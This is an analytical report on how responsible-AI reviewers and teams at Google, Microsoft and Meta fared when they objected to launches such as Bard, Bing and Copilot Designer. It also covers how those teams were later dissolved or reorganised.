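In October 2023, Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, although the settlement's targets apply only to housing. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label. Black users received about 43–44% of the impressions when the label was housing, 55–60% when it was jobs or credit, and 60–65% when the system was off. The test used one ad and three audiences, so it can't show how job and credit ads fare in general, but it suggests that Meta applied the system much less strictly where no court required results. The researchers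 recommended that Meta publish its targets for these ads, since outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether the system is falling short or doing only as much as Meta intended.

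## What happened when responsible-AI staff objected

Facebook's Responsible AI team apparently had no veto over launches. Google and Microsoft gave their reviewers more say, and enough disputes at the two companies have become public to allow a comparison. In some cases the company refused or restricted a product, while in others it launched despite the objections or skipped the review.

### A lending tool and a voice imitator

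In September 2020 a financial company asked Google's cloud business for AI to help it decide whom to lend to. Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. But the committee that vetted custom deals, known inside the company as Lemonaid, discussed the project for weeks and voted unanimously against it, according to Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021). The committee feared that software trained on past lending would repeat past discrimination.

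The committee then told sales staff to pass up every deal involving creditworthiness. This seems to be the halt in credit projects that Google described in its reports. Reuters says the committee had about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, while Google mentions four senior executives, so Reuters may have included advisers. By either count, the people who objected to the project also had the power to reject it.

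Microsoft's best-known early case ended in a compromise. Its Custom Neural Voice software could reproduce a person's voice from a short sample, which could help people with impaired speech but could also be used to fake statements by politicians. Natasha Crampton told Reuters that the Sensitive Uses panel debated the software for more than two years and consulted Microsoft president Brad Smith before clearing it for full release in February 2021. Microsoft must verify that people have consented to having their voices copied, and a team that includes Responsible AI Champs must approve purchases.

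Two years is a long delay for a software product, so the panel evidently had some power. Crampton doesn't say in her account whether the product team resisted, or whether the panel ever wanted to refuse the release. Reuters got both stories from the companies' own ethics chiefs. Jascha Galaski, of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, told Reuters that company committees could work very well if they became transparent and independent, but did not think this was realistic.

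### Reading emotions from faces

Both companies also restricted software that purportedly reads emotions from faces. In 2020 Google's Advanced Technology Review Council held back new services of this kind. Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team (RESIN), told Reuters that one reason was that cultures associate different feelings with the same facial expression. The following year, a second ethics committee in the cloud business put an older service under review. That service, which Google had offered since 2015, sorted photos of people into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise.

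In June 2022 Microsoft withdrew Azure Face features that customers were already using. The service would stop inferring emotions and attributes such as gender, age and hair, and new users would lose access to those features within days. Crampton, quoted in Fortune (2022), said the new Responsible AI Standard required the change. New customers also had to apply for access to facial recognition, and existing ones had a year to get their particular uses approved, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*.

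The known objectors were outside the company. Hill (2022), in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’*, reported that activists and academics had argued for years that such software could be biased, unreliable or invasive. Employees may have made the same argument in private. The Standard turned this criticism into a requirement for the product.

The withdrawal was narrower than the headlines suggested. Sixteen:Nine's *Microsoft’s Azure Face AI Platform Phasing Out Emotion, Identity Measurements* reprinted Crampton's statement that Microsoft would not provide "open-ended API access" to emotion inference. An API lets other companies' programs use a service, so this wording left Microsoft free to use the technology itself. Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* noted that the promise to retire emotion inference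 covered only Azure Face.

Microsoft also kept the technology for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app that describes objects for people with visual impairments. There is a good case for this exception, because a blind person may want to know whether a friend is smiling. But if software can't reliably tell what people feel, it can't do so for blind users either, so Microsoft must have considered who would benefit as well as whether the technology worked.

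### Bard

Google had a chatbot, Meena, in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to three people quoted in The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. In March 2023, Google released Bard over the objections of two of its reviewers.

Google's priorities changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its leaders declared a "code red" in December. Kent Walker, the senior vice president over RESIN, met the Advanced Technology Review Council and told its members that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, was pushing hard to release Google's AI. In a recording that The New York Times reviewed, Gennai summarized Walker's message for her staff: "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." She added that some executives had said they would maintain safety standards.

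That December, Gennai also told RESIN that it might have to compromise. Google scored products in several categories on their readiness for release. Child safety still required a score of 100%, but for fairness "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something", Gennai said, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Victor reported in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that managers on the chatbot project talked of "Bard speed", meaning that a legal review of a new feature could start and finish in a day.

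Employees who tested Bard before launch found serious faults. One wrote that its instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and another wrote that its scuba advice could kill someone. In February 2023 an employee posted "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch" in an internal message group, where nearly 7,000 people viewed it.

In March two RESIN reviewers submitted a risk evaluation recommending that Google block the launch. Gennai changed the evaluation, and two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that she removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Gennai replied that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and had added risks to the evaluation. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead.

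Gennai told Bloomberg that the decision to launch was not hers alone. She said she passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March and said it had kept the release limited because of these internal debates.

Gennai did not deny removing the recommendation, and gave a reason why it didn't belong in the document. The two accounts conflict over whether the edited document made Bard look safer, which could only be settled by comparing the two versions. Her reason is also hard to reconcile with Google's one-page summary of the review process, in which reviewers decide whether the company should pursue a project.

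Executives may have good reasons to overrule a reviewer. A small release with warnings can expose faults that internal tests miss, and some employees thought Bard was safer than its competitors. But the senior leaders could weigh the two reviewers' recommendation to stop the launch only if someone told them about it, and Gennai did not say in either of her published explanations that she had.

The group that approved Bard also sounds a lot like the Advanced Technology Review Council, whose executives came from the same parts of the company. If it was the council, the reviewers' concerns went to the people Walker had already told to fast-track AI projects.

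### Bing and the Deployment Safety Board

Around May 2022, about nine months before Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, ethicists and other employees at the company wrote documents warning that the technology could spread disinformation on Facebook, weaken critical thinking and erode the factual basis of society. Some argued that software that sometimes generated false information was particularly unsuitable for a search engine.

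Three people involved told The New York Times that ethics experts working on the chatbot could not find out what data OpenAI had used to build its systems. Crampton replied that key people had access to the training data, and that Microsoft had made the chatbot more accurate by linking it to search results. The link to search at least partly addresses the worry about false answers, but not the warnings about disinformation or critical thinking. Microsoft launched the chatbot in February 2023.

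A second dispute over Bing concerns a review that Microsoft did not carry out in time. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most capable models before release. Microsoft (2023) dated the board's procedures to 2021 in a paper for the British government. A model that crossed any capability threshold set by the two companies had to go to the board before its first release or its use in another product. Staff prepared documents showing how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including the results of attacks by testers. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately.

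In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told The New York Times (Roose, 2024) that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft started the test without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

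Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied that the Indian test had used any OpenAI model. Some newspapers, including the NZ Herald, published the story with his denial. After the article appeared, Shaw confirmed that Bing had run "a small flight" (a trial with a limited number of users) that included results from an early version of GPT-4. He said the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later.

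This is the best-supported failure among these cases because Microsoft admitted it after first denying it. In its paper for the British government, written after the test, the company had presented GPT-4 as an example of the board's work without mentioning India.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, described the incident in court in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She thought the model posed no great risk but that OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness. She played down the immediate danger even though they had an interest in making OpenAI look careless.

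Her argument about precedent is strong. A board that meets after a test has begun can still order changes, but it can't protect the people who have already used the product. If approval comes later anyway, a product team with a deadline has little reason to wait for it.

### Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, was not on the responsible-AI staff, but his case shows what could happen to a warning that came in after launch. GZERO Media's *Troubling images plague Microsoft’s Copilot* describes him as a tester assigned to the technology, but Jones calls the work his own research. He set out his account in letters to Microsoft's board, Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency (Jones, 2024, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*).

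In early December 2023 Jones found a way around some of the safeguards on DALL·E 3, the OpenAI image generator behind Microsoft's Copilot Designer. Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI himself, and he did. On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend the model. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the post deleted immediately and would explain why by email. Jones deleted it and says he never received an explanation.

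Jones kept testing and found that Copilot Designer could add sexual content that nobody had asked for. Given only the words "car accident", it produced a picture of a woman in underwear kneeling in front of a car. It also made realistic pictures of teenagers with assault rifles. OpenAI had acknowledged the problem of unrequested sexual content, in milder terms, when it released the underlying model in October 2023, so Microsoft could have known about it without Jones's tests.

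Jones sent several reports to the Office of Responsible AI. He found that its email address forwarded messages to five employees. He received no tracking number and could find no promised response time. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not pass reports about the product on to the product team. If so, complaints went only to people who could not fix the product. This is Jones's account of a private conversation, and Microsoft's public reply did not address it. The company praised his testing and said it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels" (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery generated with help*).

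Jones first asked Microsoft to take the product down until it was safer. When that failed, he suggested adding warnings and changing the Android app's rating from "Everyone" to "Mature 17+". Microsoft could reasonably refuse to withdraw an image generator over some offensive pictures, since no such product is free of them. The smaller requests would have been much easier to grant, and it is harder to see a good reason for refusing them. In February 2024, Jones repeated his concerns in an internal post that had more than 70,000 views.

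On 6 March 2024 he wrote to the FTC and to the Microsoft board committee that oversees responsible AI, and the press reported his letters the same day. By 8 March Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts he had complained about, and its image generator would not produce images of children with assault rifles, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). It still produced images of violent car crashes. Microsoft attributed the changes to continuous monitoring and adjustment.

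The timing makes publicity a much more likely cause. Jones had reported the rifle pictures internally before mid-February, and they were still there three weeks later. Microsoft dealt with them within two days of his letters becoming public, so the fix can't have been very difficult. O'Brien also reports Jones as saying that ChatGPT already had safeguards against many of the same images.

### Research papers at Google

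The best-known dispute in this field led to the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the two leaders of Google's Ethical AI team. It began in 2020, when Google stopped them from publishing a paper warning that large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, could produce abusive or discriminatory language.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper had ignored relevant research and that Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met certain conditions. Google treated this as a resignation, but Gebru says the company fired her. Her departure also followed her criticism of Google's diversity efforts. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of breaking its code of conduct by copying work emails to a personal account. Mitchell told The New York Times that she had been trying to help Google release products responsibly and avoid regulation.

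Another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, had a similar dispute. In a paper, he used mathematical arguments to warn that the largest AI models were more open to attack and posed unusual privacy risks. According to The New York Times, Google's reviewers demanded substantial changes, and El Mhamdi refused and released the paper through the École Polytechnique, a French university. In what appears to be the same dispute, he told Bloomberg that Google had questioned his use of its name and that he had offered to drop it. He left in early 2023, complaining of "research censorship".

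None of these researchers was trying to block a particular launch, so their cases can't show whether reviewers could block one. Product teams at Google could usually skip an ethics review, but two employees told Bloomberg that research papers had to have one. Any company may want to check what it publishes under its name, but this rule made it harder to publish a warning about AI than to put AI in many products.

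### Why some objections succeeded

The product cases differ in what the company had at stake, when the objection came and who made the decision.

| Case | What the company had at stake | When the objection or review came | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: lending tool | One customer's project | Before Google took the work | The deal committee | Refusal |
| Google: new emotion features | Additions to existing services | Before release | The Advanced Technology Review Council | Held back |
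| Microsoft: voice imitation | A new cloud product | More than two years before full release | The Sensitive Uses panel, after consulting Smith | Release with limits |
| Microsoft: emotion inference | Some features of one service | After release | Microsoft, applying its new Standard | Withdrawal from Azure Face |
| Google: Bard | Its answer to ChatGPT | Weeks or less before release | Senior executives | Limited release |
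| Microsoft: Bing chatbot | A new version of its search engine | About nine months before release | Not public | Release |
| Microsoft: Bing test in India | An early trial of that search engine | After the test began | The Deployment Safety Board | Later approval |
| Microsoft: Copilot Designer | A consumer product it was advertising | After release | Not public | Some prompts blocked |

Commercial importance is the explanation that best fits the results. The companies refused or restricted a customer's project, some secondary features and a specialised cloud product, but went ahead with the chatbots, which their chief executives wanted. Google expected credit scoring to be a very large market too, but it could turn down one lender without falling behind competitors in its main business.

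Meena and Bard are the closest comparison, because both were Google chatbots and staff had similar worries about them. Google had better safeguards by 2023, which may explain part of the change, but employees who spoke to the press said ChatGPT had made the company more willing to take risks. Competition from ChatGPT can't explain everything, because Microsoft's employees wrote their warnings about Bing months before ChatGPT came out, when the company was already planning to use OpenAI's models.

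An early objection is easier to act on because the company has spent less and announced less. The lending tool and the voice software fit this pattern. But the warnings about Bing came early and did not stop the launch, and Microsoft withdrew emotion inference when it was already on sale. Timing probably matters most when the company doesn't much mind losing the product.

An objection was much more likely to succeed when the people objecting also made the decision. Google's deal committee could itself refuse the lending project. Bard's reviewers could only write an evaluation, which their director could edit and other executives could overrule, and Jones had no formal role.

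But formal authority was not enough. The Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review models before release, but Microsoft ran the Indian test without its review. Google was able to release Bard without changing the council's powers. The council had blocked emotion features in 2020, but in late 2022 Walker told its members that releasing AI was the company's priority. They were executives who reported to Pichai, directly or through others, and would have found it very difficult to refuse him.

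A more charitable explanation for the pattern is that executives may honestly have thought a biased lending tool too dangerous and a chatbot worth trying. The harm from a biased lending tool is easy to describe and may be illegal, whereas the harm from a chatbot is spread over millions of conversations and comes with benefits that are hard to estimate. This is a fair defence of the decision to launch Bard, but it doesn't excuse removing the reviewers' recommendation or testing a model on the public before the board had seen it.

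### How cases become public

These cases are a biased sample of the disputes inside the companies. Companies have a reason to publicise their refusals, which make them look principled, and both of Reuters' main examples came from executives in charge of ethics. Employees have a reason to leak the launches they failed to stop. The New York Times drew on 15 current and former employees of the two companies, and Bloomberg on 18 from Google.

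The largest group may be changes that are never reported. A product manager might add a filter after a short conversation with a reviewer, or drop an idea that would obviously fail review. Neither the company nor the reviewer has much reason to make such changes public.

An invented example shows how misleading the public cases could be. Suppose reviewers at each of two companies object to 100 products. Managers at the first company cancel 15, change 80 and launch 5 unchanged. Managers at the second cancel 3 and launch 97 unchanged. If each company tells reporters about three cancellations and employees leak three unchanged launches, the public sees three cases of each kind at both companies. Yet managers acted on 95 of the objections at the first company and 3 at the second.

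The dates also make these cases hard to interpret. The refusals and restrictions date mostly from 2020 to 2022, and the failures from 2022 to 2024. The offices may have lost power in between, and the pressure on Google's council suggests that this happened at Google. But reporters also became much more interested in AI after ChatGPT, so a dispute that would have passed unnoticed in 2020 could be front-page news in 2023.

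Whether employees leak also depends on what they stand to lose. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the company's standard exit papers barred former staff from criticising it, and those who refused to sign risked losing their shares. He refused, risking about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI later said it had never taken back anyone's shares and would drop the clause. If Kokotajlo had signed, the public might not have heard about the Indian test until Campbell testified two years later.

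## Why teams were closed, split or moved from 2022 to 2024

Between September 2022 and April 2024, Meta, Microsoft and Google closed or rearranged five teams that worked on responsible AI or on the wider ethics of their products. Most of the staff kept jobs at the same company, but they usually lost their own team, with a manager whose main job was preventing harm.

| Date | Team | Size | Where the staff went | Company's reason |
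|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Meta: Responsible Innovation | About two dozen | Most to other jobs at Meta | Teams for specific issues would use the resources better |
| March 2023 | Microsoft: Ethics and Society | About 30 in 2020, about seven at the end | Most to other parts of Microsoft; the last seven lost their jobs | People in product teams would do the work |
| November 2023 | Meta: Responsible AI | About 25, down from nearly 40 | Most to generative AI, the rest to AI infrastructure | The work would "scale" better |
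| January 2024 | Google: RESIN | Roughly 30 | 90% to Trust and Safety | Responsible AI would be at the centre of Trust and Safety |
| April 2024 | Google: responsible-AI teams in Google Research | Not public | Google DeepMind | They would be closer to the people building models |

### Meta's Responsible Innovation team

Margaret Stewart, a Facebook vice president, set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to help product groups find possible harms to society before launch. Its engineers and ethics specialists consulted academics, users and outside privacy experts. In 2021 Stewart explained in a blog post why she was optimistic about the team's work. Meta disbanded the team a year later (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). The company said it would find new roles for most members but did not guarantee one for everyone.

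Meta said it was still committed to the Responsible Innovation team's goals. A spokesperson argued that issue-specific teams could make better use of the company's resources, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta Dissolves its “Responsible Innovation Team”*. A team that works only on child safety, for example, can learn far more about the subject than a group of generalists. But part of Responsible Innovation's job was to notice harms that nobody at Meta was working on yet, and it is not obvious that specialists in known problems would do this.

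Meta also had less money than usual. In July 2022 it reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and Mark Zuckerberg warned that teams would shrink. Its shares had lost more than half their value since January. The team's two dozen salaries made little difference to Meta's costs, but a team that succeeds by preventing problems is hard to defend in a general round of cuts.

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

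Ethics and Society was part of Microsoft's AI organisation, separate from the Office of Responsible AI. In 2020 it had roughly 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. The team created Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagine how a product might hurt people. In Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a former member said that product teams would read the office's principles and not know how to apply them. Ethics and Society showed them how, and wrote rules where there were none.

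In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people. John Montgomery, the corporate vice president in charge, explained the cut in a recorded meeting, saying the pressure from Kevin Scott and Satya Nadella to get OpenAI's latest models to customers was "very very high". One employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined. He also said the team was "evolving" and would put more of its energy into individual product teams. On 6 March 2023 the remaining members learned in a video call that Microsoft was closing the team, as part of 10,000 layoffs across the company.

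Crampton later defended the closure as a better way to organise the work. In the recording, however, Montgomery gave speed as the reason for moving people, which suggests another motive. The recording is better evidence than a press statement because he was talking to the affected staff. The two motives are compatible, since managers may have believed that embedded specialists would do more good and delay fewer launches.

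In 2022 the team had written a memo about Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures. In tests, a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as photography, produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. In the memo, the team warned of harm to artists' livelihoods and to Microsoft's brand. The team also questioned OpenAI's terms, which gave users full ownership of the images they created.

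The team suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's real work to anyone who searched for their name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in several countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true, since Microsoft may have made other changes.

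### The breakup of Meta's Responsible AI team

Meta's Responsible AI team had been in decline for more than a year before the company broke it up. In June 2022 Meta announced that it was decentralising its AI work (Meta, 2022). Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, wrote that a central AI organisation had advantages, but that its work was hard to integrate deeply into products and product teams sometimes could not cover the "last mile" on their own.

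Meta moved the AI teams that worked on recommendations, advertising and user protection into product engineering. Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022) reported that Jerome Pesenti, the vice president who had led the AI organisation for four years and helped design the new structure, was leaving the company.

Meta moved the Responsible AI team to a different group, Social Impact. This was odd, because the reorganisation was meant to bring AI specialists closer to products. The team's main tool, Fairness Flow, was useful only if engineers chose to run it on their models, and many of the people who might have persuaded them had just moved to another part of the company.

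Meta's Responsible AI team had about 30 members in 2020, when it took that name, and later grew to nearly 40. It had shrunk to an estimated 25 before the breakup, according to Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes at Significant Cost*, which cites Business Insider. Meta had several rounds of mass layoffs in this period, during what Zuckerberg called a drive for efficiency.

The team's work also shifted towards compliance. One insider described the new priority as making sure "we don't break any laws or get sued again", possibly a reference to the housing discrimination case. That settlement's targets were legally binding and had a deadline. Meeting them was useful, but the work was much narrower than the team's original aim and may have left little time for problems that had not come up in court.

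In November 2023 Meta moved most of the remaining members of its Responsible AI team to its generative AI group, which it had formed that February to build products. The others joined AI infrastructure, which makes the systems and tools engineers use to develop and run AI. Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023) describes the change as part of a broader plan to put more resources into generative AI. Meta had started releasing image and text tools for advertisers the month before and announced two video and image editing tools days earlier.

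A spokesperson said Meta would keep investing in safe and responsible AI, and that the changes would "allow us to better scale to meet our future needs". According to IBTimes UK, Meta spokesperson Jon Carvill added that the staff would continue to support "relevant cross-Meta efforts".

The argument about "scale" is reasonable, because Meta ran thousands of models and 25 people could not examine them all. The staff who joined AI infrastructure could reach far more products than before if they built a fairness test into the software that every engineer used to train models. Those who joined the generative AI group could influence a chatbot while its developers were still choosing its training data. Meta did not say whether it planned to do either.

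The breakup also made it harder to check Meta's older models for ranking posts, showing ads and moderating content, which still affected billions of people. Someone employed to work on generative AI could not easily spend a month checking whether job recommendations favoured men. Specialists in two departments could "support" a common effort, but somebody else would have to start it. The company's statement did not mention who would maintain the shared guidelines or decide which problems mattered most.

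Meta reorganised the work again in May 2025, dividing its generative AI staff between a products team and a unit for its underlying models, as Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* reported. The company hoped smaller teams would develop products faster, which had also been an aim of the 2023 reshuffle. Embedded specialists are exposed to every such change because they have to follow the product groups they work for.

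### Google's review team and researchers

Google moved RESIN into its compliance office in 2022. In January 2024 Jen Gennai, RESIN's founder and leader, suddenly left the team, and Google transferred 90% of the staff to Trust and Safety, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Trust and Safety was in global affairs, the division where RESIN had started. Google said the reviews would continue and that the move brought responsible AI to the centre of its Trust and Safety work, but gave few details of how the reviews would work.

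RESIN had just finished its busiest year. A team of 30 may have been too small to handle the surge in generative AI products, and a larger department could offer more help. Google had already been spreading the work, and by 2023 some product areas had their own review processes. The split came ten months after the dispute over Bard, but no public evidence connects the two.

RESIN's reviewers moved to Trust and Safety, which is a central department, so they did not start reporting to product managers. They did lose their separate identity and their founder. Press reports often group RESIN with the teams that companies dispersed into product groups, which is misleading.

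In April 2024 Google transferred the responsible-AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind so that they would work nearer to the people developing the models, according to *Building for our AI future*, Pichai's note to employees that month. All of Google Research's model-building teams were moving to DeepMind too, so responsible-AI researchers who stayed behind would have been studying models made in another organisation. Pichai also said the changes made it clearer who was accountable, and that Google was putting more money into testing.

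Google partly reversed this in 2026. That August, it was preparing to move about 90 AI responsibility staff from DeepMind to global affairs, which also handles lobbying. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the move to early September. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers and studied the psychological effects of chatbots.

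Some team members feared losing access to Gemini's developers and no longer knowing which questions to ask, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal. Several asked to join research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. The company replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on the safety of its models and products.

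Google wanted these specialists near the models in 2024 and near one another in 2026. Either choice is defensible, but the specialists' fears in 2026 are hard to dismiss because Google had used the same argument two years earlier.

### The case for embedding

The best argument for embedding responsible-AI specialists in product teams is that they can influence a design early, while it is still easy to change. Suppose a team is building a chatbot that remembers its users. A specialist who sits with the engineers can suggest in the first week that the chatbot forget health information after a day. A central reviewer might first see the design two weeks before launch, when the same change would mean rebuilding the database, and would probably settle for a warning label.

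Embedded staff also know the technology better. They can see which tests the engineers skipped and which safeguard is failing, while an outsider depends on what the team chooses to write down. Embedding can cover more products too, because each product group pays for its own specialists.

Some product teams also dislike outsiders who arrive late and tell them to stop. They may be more willing to listen to a colleague who has helped them launch products before, and they are less likely to hide a problem from someone who works beside them.

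### The case for a central team

The weakness of embedding is that specialists answer to managers with launch dates to meet. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that the company does not judge product managers and engineers mainly on privacy. It judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch.

Without a central team, product groups may also adopt different standards. Two groups using Fairness Flow, for example, could choose conflicting definitions of fairness and each truthfully report that it had passed. Someone has to choose between the definitions and remember what the company decided for the last similar product.

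A central team can also tell senior executives things a product group would rather they didn't hear. Platformer noted that such teams have to say "no" or "slow down" and sometimes put legal risks in writing, which can embarrass the company in court. This creates friction, but a company that removes that friction may learn of serious risks only after launch.

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, knew Microsoft's embedded approach from a visit several years earlier and thought the company had been sincere about it. But she told Meyer that the approach was "probably not long-term stable" without an extra central team (*Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, 2023).

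A central team is not necessarily independent, however. Montgomery called Ethics and Society a "central hub", but it belonged to an organisation with orders to release OpenAI's models quickly, and its own vice president closed it. A central team whose head reports to an executive with launch targets lacks independence in much the same way as an embedded specialist.

Embedded staff are better at finding and fixing faults, while a central team is better at setting rules and settling disputes. A company can have both, as Microsoft does with its responsible-AI office and its network of champions. The strongest criticism of Meta is that it sent its specialists to other departments without describing any central responsible-AI team to support them.

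### What evidence would decide between them

None of the companies backed its reorganisation with figures comparing embedded specialists with central reviewers. A company could produce such figures by embedding specialists in a randomly chosen half of its product groups for a year and leaving the other half with central reviewers. An outside panel could then examine a sample of launches from both halves without knowing which arrangement each product had used.

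In a hypothetical example, the panel examines 200 launches from each half. It finds a serious risk that nobody had dealt with in 10 of the centrally reviewed products (5%) and 24 of the products with embedded specialists (12%). If the products with embedded specialists also launched six weeks sooner on average, the company could weigh the time saved against the additional missed risks. The result could just as well go the other way, with embedded specialists catching faults that central reviewers never see.

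A fall in formal objections after a reorganisation could mean that specialists were fixing problems earlier, or that they had stopped complaining. As well as counting objections, the company would need to examine what changed in the products, how often managers rejected advice and what happened afterwards. It would also have to weigh severity, since one dangerous product can matter more than twenty minor faults.

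A random trial may be impractical in a company that reorganises every year. Records from before and after a change would still help, especially if some product groups changed before others. Without such records, the debate relies mostly on former employees, who saw the problems but had reasons to value their own teams, and on executives defending their own decisions.

### Meta automates its risk reviews

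In 2025 Meta gave product teams more control over a different check, the risk review of new features. For years, human reviewers had examined new features of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy, harm to minors and the spread of harmful content. Teams could not release a feature to billions of users without the reviewers' approval. Internal documents obtained for *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) indicated that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments.

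Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the areas of risk and the requirements for dealing with them. The team itself must verify that it has met the requirements before launch. People still review some projects, for example if the risks are new or the team wants more advice, but human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to ask for it.

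The first step resembles Microsoft's tool, which also uses a team's answers to select requirements. But Microsoft says that experts from outside the team review its generative AI products before release. At Meta, a team that misunderstands the questionnaire may also be the only one checking the result.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. This could be true even if 90% of decisions were automated, since most app updates are small. But according to the documents, Meta was also considering automation in areas that are not obviously low-risk: AI safety, risks to young people, and "integrity", which includes violent content and falsehoods.

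There is a good case for automating reviews of routine changes. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, said automation could cut duplicated work and that a company wanting both speed and quality would have to use more AI, with human checks. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the company was "empowering product teams". Krieger agreed that reviews could be more efficient but warned that earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

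Meta's audits could help settle this disagreement. If the company automated 9,000 of 10,000 assessments a year, a 1% error rate would mean 90 wrong decisions. Whether that was tolerable would depend on how many of them concerned children rather than minor details such as the colour of a button. Meta could publish the error rate and how serious the errors were without revealing its products.

The law still limited what Meta could change. Current and former employees said a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required the company to review products for privacy. Oversight of products and data in the European Union would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland, according to an internal announcement, so European users may have kept more human review than American users.

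### The chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, write false medical information, and argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The rules were in a document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what behaviour staff and contractors should accept when they built and trained the company's generative AI.

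According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. The rules included a caution that they did not necessarily describe ideal or preferable answers, but they set the limits of what was acceptable. These conversations were therefore within limits that senior staff had approved.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company should never have allowed such conversations. He said Meta had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and acknowledged that it had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised some other passages that Reuters flagged, and it declined to release the updated rules.

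Senator Edward Markey wrote to Zuckerberg about chatbots in September 2023, two months before Meta broke up the Responsible AI team. His office's 2025 *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots* argues that Meta showed disregard for child safety by not revising its rules until the press exposed them. Meta later stopped its chatbots from having romantic conversations or discussing self-harm with teenagers, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens*.

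Stone's claim that the passages were mistakes is hard to accept in full. A single bad example could go unnoticed in a document of that length, but several departments had approved the rules, and the permission for romantic talk came with examples and an age limit for some kinds of language, so someone had evidently thought about what to allow. The ethicist may have objected to this part and been overruled, or may have approved the document without studying every example.

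### Why the sequence does not prove cause

Meta dispersed its Responsible AI team in 2023, and less than two years later the public learned that the company's rules allowed its chatbots to flirt with children. This sequence is weak evidence that the breakup led to the rules, because the team might not have stopped them if it had survived. It had mostly worked on bias and could not veto launches. Deciding what a chatbot could say to a child would probably have been someone else's job.

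The rules had also been reviewed. The chief ethicist's approval suggests that Meta's problem was more the judgement of the people involved, or the pressure on them, than the lack of anyone to ask. A central team with its own manager might have argued harder, or it might have signed the document too.

In the same period, Meta was competing with OpenAI and Google. In early 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hate speech, and employees heard about the automated risk reviews soon afterwards. Any of these, or a shared preference for speed among Meta's leaders, could have contributed to both the breakup and the looser rules for chatbots. To show that the breakup affected the chatbot rules, an investigator would need the drafts of the rules, the dates, and a record of whether former Responsible AI staff saw the drafts or objected.

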